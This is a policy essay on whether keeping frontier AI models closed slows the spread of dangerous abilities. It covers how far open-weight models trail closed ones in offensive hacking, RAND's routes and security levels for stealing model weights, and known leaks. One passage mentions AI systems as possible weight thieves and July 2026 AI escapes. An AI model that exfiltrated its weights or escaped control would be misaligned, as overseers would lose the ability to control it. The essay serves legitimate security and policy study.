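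Their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), adds that restriction is brittle, because a society that relies on it is badly exposed if someone leaks the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the related worry that the effort to keep models from bad actors will take money and political attention away from improving cyber infrastructure. Some governments may already be losing faith in restriction. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now confine these abilities to well-meaning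 users.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is difficult in practice. Legislatures, agencies and companies all have to act, and the American federal government does not have a strong record of coordinating them. When institutions are slow, the extra months gained by delay are more valuable if the work is already under way, but they are nearly worthless if nobody has started. Resilience can also conflict with other kinds of safety. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends early warning systems and whistleblower protections, which should help however AI develops. It also cautiously recommends more competition, including through open model releases, but concedes that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

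### The nuclear analogy

Toner thinks nuclear nonproliferation has worked fairly well, and asks what would have happened if bomb-making had improved as fast as AI, so that a bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants and the large stocks of uranium. Eventually the traces of uranium in a few acres of soil would be enough for a bomb, and inspectors would have to visit farmhouses. The system would become more invasive and less effective, which is what she expects of permanent AI restrictions.

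A defender of the analogy can answer that soil is the wrong comparison. Uranium occurs naturally almost everywhere, but AI chips have to be manufactured. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Unlike uranium, chips can also have built-in security features. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding these to the chips' own software, so that a chip could, for example, report its location or stop working if someone moved it without permission.

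This answer works only while a dangerous model needs a data centre. Millions of homes already have gaming computers whose chips have no such features, so the answer fails once the model can run on one. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn doubt that chip controls will last even that long. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect that Chinese companies could in time learn to make their own. They accept that export controls gain some time, which puts their view close to Toner's.

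Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so controlling nuclear materials burdened most people little. Restricting AI could hold back medicine, education and ordinary business. A defender of restriction can reply that developers need to restrict only the dangerous capabilities, for instance by offering help with hazardous virology only to verified scientists. Hacking skills are harder to separate, though.

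Their remaining objection is that even an old and crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. This is a good point about rivalry between states but a weaker one about terrorism. A model that gets a novice through the last difficult step of making a pathogen is far more dangerous than one that almost does, so the threshold can be nearly as sharp as with a bomb.

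For biological weapons, synthetic DNA may be a better counterpart to enriched uranium than chips are, because its sellers can check the order and the customer. Greenblatt thinks strict screening could remove most of the risk from models that only help amateurs, though not from models that help design new pathogens. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan also want better screening. Screening works however widely the models have spread, so people who disagree about keeping models closed can support it. Hacking has no physical ingredient that a government could control in the same way.

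### The questions that divide the positions

Values account for some of the disagreement, since people weigh liberty and safety differently. Much of the rest depends on facts:

1. How far do open-weight models trail closed ones on the dangerous abilities themselves? If the lag is only a few weeks, holding a model back gains little beyond what forecasting already provides.
2. Can developers keep thieves and insiders from taking the weights? Lasting restriction requires them to succeed for years, while a four-month delay requires only four months.
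3. How quickly does recreation become cheap enough for a small group? Toner's case against lasting restriction depends on this happening within a few years.
4. Will foreign developers reach the same abilities, and will they publish the weights? An agreement with China would strengthen the case for restriction more than any American law could.
5. Do defenders finish useful work during the delay? If they don't, the benefit shrinks to whatever attacks the delay itself prevents.
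6. Who has the advantage once both sides have the same tools? Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks it may well be defenders in hacking, because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before releasing it. Early evidence may come from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges to have reached Mythos's level. If attackers keep the advantage, as they may with engineered viruses, the danger does not end with the transition and the case for lasting restriction is stronger.
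7. How fast will AI advance, and would slowing it help? The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years and disputes Kapoor and Narayanan's view that advanced AI will spread slowly through society. If the jump comes that soon, defenders may face several new threats before they have dealt with the first, and pacing might give them more time than hiding the weights of any one model.

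## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Estimates range from two to ten months, depending on what people test and how they count the lag. The lag has usually been longer in hacking than in general ability.

### Counting the days

The lag is the time between the day a closed model first matched the open model's score on a common scale and the day the open model's weights became public. Raschka calculated lags with the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models released years apart. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

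By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had published a better open-weight model in the previous 29 days. The best one available was still at the level closed models had reached on 1 September. The lag grows by a day every day and falls only when a better open-weight model comes out. If developers published one every three months, and each was two months behind when it came out, the lag would grow from two months to five before each new release and average three and a half.

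64 days is therefore close to the shortest wait. An ability that first appeared in a stronger closed model a week after Fable 5.1 could still have been unavailable for download in December. The average lag over the whole cycle is more useful than the lag on release day for estimating how long closure keeps a particular ability from the public.

Even the average lag covers only closed models that open-weight models have already matched. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a study of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes two questions. The first is how old the closed models are that today's best open-weight model has just matched, and analysts can answer it. The second is how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. People usually want to know this, but nobody can answer it until an open-weight model catches up.

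A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same day. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, 31 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. If closed models gain 10 points a month, a 30-point gap amounts to three months. If they speed up to 20 points a month and open-weight developers stay three months behind, the gap grows to 60 points, but each new ability still becomes public after three months.

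### General ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to estimate that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a four-month gap.

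Both figures favour the open-weight models. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch treated an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed one was clearly better. In the October study, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. In the May study, Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and accepted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the estimates. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

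The score gap in the May study averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by how long they take a person. If that still held in May, the best closed models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

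In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using a single scale for the whole period, because each benchmark stops being informative once models master it. They divided the history into three eras, chose benchmarks for each, and measured how long open-weight developers took to match the closed model that began the era. OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an open-weight model matched it after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

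Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, which would make the first era's catch-up time about 17 months. Three eras are few for a trend, and the halving depends on which closed model the time is measured from. If it is GPT-5.2, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, or by less than a third. The method also starts measuring just after a closed developer has jumped ahead, so it measures how quickly others copy a breakthrough, which may differ from how far behind they usually are.

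In the summer of 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, so a higher score may not mean a better model.

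### Hacking

A general index is a poor guide to the abilities people most want to restrict. Testers have measured hacking better than the others.

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. AISI used 70 short problems in areas such as finding flaws in software and breaking cryptography, and sorted them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 someone with three to ten. The other eight required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

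In the longer test, models attacked The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write). GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which left it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

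AISI summarized the two tests as showing a lag of four to seven months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short problems that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per problem and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could spend the savings on more attempts, which would help with steps the model sometimes gets right but not with steps it can't do.

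AISI considers the network test weaker evidence than the short problems because it tested models on fewer networks than problems. AISI also can't tell from the network test whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of what it was doing in a long task. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the open-weight models to perform their best, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

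That kind of effort can matter a lot. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study in which Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex could handle tasks that take a person about three hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and tasks that take more than ten hours when it had ten million. A tester who sets too small a budget may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

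Lyptus estimated that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. It also found that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open-weight model with that lag could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

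The same model can have a short lag in general ability and a long one in hacking. Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on general ability when its weights came out. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall on hacking in a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible reason. If Moonshot trained Kimi mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, Kimi would have learned less about hacking.

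There is much less public evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. Because the lag differs so much between hacking and general ability, the lag for biological weapons may not match the lag for hacking.

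### One model, four lags

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest version of Llama 3.1, on 23 July 2024. That November, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the model had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka puts its lag at 71 days, which must be measured from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Epoch's October 2025 study rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 33 days old when Llama was released. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and concluded that Llama had taken more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4.

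| Analysis | Closed model that Llama 3.1 matched | That model's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 report, via TIME | First GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 16 months |
| WeirdML | GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | More than a year |
| Raschka | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 71 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 33 days |

The lags differ so much because closed models improved slowly in those years. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the models that overtook it were only slightly better. The top score rose from 126 with the first GPT-4 to 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months later, so an error of one point in Llama's score could change its lag by almost four months.

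The frontier has since moved faster, rising 8 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A one-point error therefore now changes the estimated lag by only about one month, which makes recent measurements more trustworthy. Plotting the 16-month and 71-day estimates on the same chart would misleadingly suggest that the lag had collapsed from one to the other.

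### What the tests leave out

The measured lag behind the same closed model can vary by benchmark. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, and Raschka treats the two as equal. On the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, R1 was still behind, and only an updated version in May 2025 caught up. On WeirdML, no open-weight model had matched the o1 models after 11 months.

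*How far behind are open models* looked for a pattern in such disagreements. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a score threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. The thresholds were usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

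The likely explanation is that open-weight developers train harder for the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from their training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also says that Chinese open-weight companies focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed ones do, because investors and users want to see them keeping up. It adds that closed models tend to do better on unfamiliar work than open-weight models with similar scores. Epoch also warns that its general figures may be too low for this reason.

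Private tests, by contrast, can overstate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can make a model perform worse than it should. Some of the private questions have also been partly exposed to closed developers, which could make closed models look better than they are. The true lag on unfamiliar problems, such as a hospital's computer network, may therefore be shorter than eight to ten months, though it is probably still longer than the public benchmarks suggest.

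Long tasks may also favour closed models. AISI measured a lag of four months on short problems with GLM-5.2 and almost seven months on the simulated network. One possible reason, according to Interconnects, is that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can learn from the many customers who use their agents for real work, while developers whose users download the model see much less of that work.

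All these lags are measured from a closed model's public release, but its developer has the model earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose for the sake of argument, it had the model for 114 days before the public got Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release. On the same assumption, Ergo trailed Anthropic's internal model by about nine and a half months.

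Open-weight developers also need time to test a finished model, so part of this difference cancels out when comparing laboratories' progress, but not when measuring how long the public went without the ability. While a model is still secret, criminals can't use it, and neither can a water company preparing for attacks. The longer lag is the relevant one for attacks prevented, and the shorter one for most defensive work.

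### Is the lag shrinking?

The gap between open and closed models is almost certainly smaller than it was in 2023. In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch's estimate that open models were about a year behind, and broad indexes no longer show a gap that large. It is less clear how the gap has changed since early 2025.

In June 2026 the software founder Dborin (2026) examined a popular chart in *Prediction* that showed how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin was sceptical and repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks from the same firm. The average lag stayed flat at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had risen moderately.

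On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. He used the Progress Index rather than the scale in the chart, so this is not an exact test of the prediction. But the best open-weight model, which had been available for a month, was 31 points behind the best closed one, and that is hard to call a tie. The flat average of five months was a better forecast than the falling line, although the measured lag was only about three months.

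Raschka's release-day figures do not fall steadily either. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, shows a much clearer fall, from 9.8 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. But the 9.8-month figure, the first and highest in that trend, comes from matching DeepSeek V3 to Claude 3 Opus. Cloutier and colleagues rate V3 almost level with GPT-4o, which would make its lag about seven months and the fall less steep.

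*How far behind are open models*, by contrast, found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of growth because Epoch changed its method and four months is well within the earlier estimate's margin of error. Epoch's *Open-weight models* found that open-weight models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on visual and spatial reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

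The measurements suggest that the lag shrank considerably up to early 2025 and has gone up and down since. Cloutier and colleagues explain that this might happen because a closed developer finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the lag shrinks as other developers work out the method, until the next jump. Anyone who fits a straight line to a period when the lag is shrinking will predict that open-weight models are about to catch up completely.

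The next jump could also be harder to copy. In May, Interconnects called it surprising that closed companies had not already pulled further ahead, given their much greater computing power, and predicted that they still would. Measurements of past lags cannot settle whether that will happen.

### Has any open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview, the April 2026 version of Mythos, is the best available test of how long keeping a model closed can stop a dangerous ability from spreading. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), it solved 73 per cent of expert-level short problems, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the network The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network,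 Cooling Tower, in three, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

No open-weight model that AISI had tested by the end of July was as good. The table gives average progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

| Model | Weights | Date | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 |
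| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 |

The figures for the open-weight models come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, which reports on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack at least once, but on average it got only about as far as Opus 4.6, which was more than five months old by then. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the five-step gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview is larger than it looks.

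Lambert judged that GLM-5.3, which was out by August, had reached Mythos's level, but Epoch's hacking index only partly supports this. Counting back six to seven months from the index's publication in mid-October gives a date around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives a date before that announcement. Either way, the index does not place GLM-5.3 clearly above Mythos Preview.

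Stronger evidence came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new simulated networks with better protection than the old ones, including antivirus software and patched machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, which AISI uses to represent the closed frontier of June 2026. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. It also concludes that the lag is still roughly the four to seven months it estimated in July, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

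In the UK AISI's cyber tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on one network and Claude Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI had disabled Mythos 5's safeguards (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026) and Kimi refused nothing, so refusals do not explain the similar results. Kimi cost about $42 per successful run.

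Mythos 5 came out about two months after Mythos Preview and is presumably at least as good at attacking networks. If so, an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview at this kind of attack since 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. That was 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Ten attempts per network are too few to show that the models are equal. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent will succeed three or fewer times in ten attempts more than a third of the time, so one model could be considerably better than the other.

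Attacking a simulated network is also different from finding unknown flaws in widely used software, where Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, before publishing the weights. Other open-weight models can already do part of this work. Epoch found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. But those fixes showed GLM-5.3 where the flaws were, whereas Mythos Preview could find flaws that nobody had reported.

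## Whether model weights will leak or be stolen

The lags in the previous section measure how quickly other developers catch up through their own work, but a leak or theft could end a closed model's lead in a day. The leading companies can probably keep their weights off the public internet for several months, since they appear to have managed it so far. They probably can't protect them from a major government that makes stealing them a priority. A public leak and a theft by a government would have very different consequences, though people who say weights can't be protected often treat them as the same failure.

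### Routes and attackers

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways an attacker might reach a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against organisations, though generally to steal things other than weights.

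RAND sorts the ways to steal model weights into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, abusing stolen logins, breaking the system that checks who may log in, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping on equipment or reaching isolated networks, getting into buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing, blackmailing or planting staff. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

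The experts also rated how likely each route was to work for attackers with different resources. They thought eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for states. The ratings apply to a single operation against a company with only basic security, but a determined attacker can try more than once. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

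RAND then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should withstand. The table gives a few of the many measures RAND lists for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-step logins, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
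| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

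Even SL5 isn't a guarantee against theft, since RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet build one. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

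They also argued about whether limiting the flow of data out of the system would help. Such a limit works because a weights file is vastly larger than a model's answers. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take almost eleven months, yet the same connection could carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for 500 people to get answers at once. A public service answering a million people at once would need about 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the whole file in four hours. This defence is therefore much better suited to a model that a company uses internally than to one it sells to the public, unless the company splits the service among many machines, each with its own limit.

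### Where the companies stand

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on Anthropic's security, guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some still much lower. In the spring of 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted parts of SL4, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limited outgoing data, but it did so through its network, while SL4 requires doing it through hardware.

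These estimates suggest slow progress, but all are informed guesses, because companies don't announce their levels and have good reason not to publish the details that would let outsiders check.

A company's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make poorly resourced attackers more dangerous. Measures that stopped a criminal syndicate in 2024 may not stop one that has a model as capable as Mythos.

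Anthropic doesn't promise to protect its weights from states. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

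For the weapons risk, Anthropic has committed to protections at least as strong as "ASL-3", a set of safeguards it first used with Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The policy in force at the time required Anthropic to be highly protected against thieves who don't work for a state. Its plans in 2024 included temporary access to the weights, subject to approval by several people, and decoy weight files to expose intruders.

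For automated AI research, Anthropic promises "moonshot" projects to find ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April 2026, but they won't protect models until they produce defenses that work. The industry recommendation may not be enough either. Anthropic wants developers to show that even users backed by top-tier states couldn't do much more harm by stealing the weights, but RAND's SL4 covers only those states' standard operations. The policy partly allows for this by saying security should match the strongest plausible attacker.

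The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter and required the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't make the weights more secure.

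### What SL5 would require

In March 2026 an industry group called the SL5 Task Force released a first draft of what the highest security level would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public. The attacker can spend several years and up to a billion dollars on the theft, and can use access its government has built up over decades.

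The draft's main defence is a network with no connection to the outside world. Every machine on it that works directly with the weights sits in a "weight enclave", which must fit inside a single building and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. Staff must move anything over that limit on encrypted drives. The draft also calls for shielded rooms, because electronic equipment gives off signals that spies can read, and for close vetting and monitoring of staff. It treats the AI itself as a possible thief, which seems less far-fetched after the July 2026 escapes that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #78*. It leaves specific defences against theft by the AI to later versions.

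According to the draft, these rules might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, which leading developers may want to do. More importantly, customers can't use a model on a network that has no outside connections. In 2025 Thiergart listed it as an open question whether a model at SL5 could answer requests at all. RAND exempts copies in commercial use from complete isolation and says that protecting them at this level needs more research. A closed model is harder to protect once it is on sale, because selling access means putting copies on connected machines. A company could therefore keep an unreleased model at SL5 long before it could do the same for one it sells access to.

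The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Preparation takes years because secure buildings and chips can't be added at short notice. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep other programs out of their memory. Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks.

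Money is another obstacle. Ladish guessed in 2024 that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid it behind rivals that didn't. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, therefore want public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. They asked more than 20 experts what mattered most for AI security, and the top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations.

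Besides money, governments may have to provide help with vetting employees, which Thiergart and colleagues doubt private companies can do well enough alone. In 2025 Thiergart also warned that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many foreign engineers it couldn't easily replace. Even if everything goes to plan, models released in 2026 and 2027 will not have SL5 protection, so anyone planning around them should assume that one of the most capable states could steal them if it tried hard enough.

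### Known leaks and thefts

The public record contains several embarrassing failures, but most of them didn't involve weights.

| Case | What got out | Who had held it | Was the model at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, to the public | Meta and approved researchers | Close to it |
| Mistral's "miqu", 2024 | Weights in compressed form, to the public | Mistral and early customers | Close to it |
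| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | Secrets | OpenAI | No model taken |
| Google's chip designs, 2024 | Secrets | Google | No model taken |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Anthropic | No model taken |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access only | Anthropic, with access through a contractor | Yes |

RAND counts at least one and arguably both of the leaked models among the most capable of their time. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked miqu, which Mistral had built on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published. In both cases the developer had given the file to outsiders, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't do with their best models. The leaks show how quickly a file spreads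 once many people hold it, but they are much weaker evidence about weights that never leave machines under the developer's control.

The Google case led to a prosecution for stealing trade secrets. Thiergart describes an engineer taking more than 500 documents on chip design. Secrets like these can help a rival build better chips or train better models, but nobody can run them as a model.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the other incidents. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private information about its technology. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The most worrying incident came in April, when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began offering the model to selected organisations. Those users could have misused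 the model, although Anthropic could still cut them off. The breach shows that a restricted release can reach people the developer did not choose.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights, and there appears to be no public record of one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026, but distillation doesn't involve taking a model's weights.

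The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen a leading model. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish makes the same point, citing leaked American intelligence files that list many targets whose hacking nobody had disclosed. Suppose someone thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a state had stolen a leading model, and expected one such theft in ten to become public. Hearing of no theft should lower that estimate only to 28 per cent.

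Silence is much better evidence about public leaks, because people would notice if a famous model became downloadable. If 99 in 100 such leaks came to light, hearing of none would lower the same 30 per cent to less than 1 per cent. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its weights have apparently not appeared publicly in more than three and a half years. Open-weight developers matched the model long before the end of that period. So far, leaks have not been the fastest way for the capabilities of leading closed models to reach the public.

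### Why a thief might keep the weights secret

A government that steals a leading model has several reasons not to publish it. Publication would give the model to rival governments and to terrorists who might attack its own cities. It would also alert the developer, which could then find out how the model was stolen and fix the weakness, and the government would lose the chance to steal the next model. The government would give up little by keeping the model secret, since it has the computing power to run the model itself.

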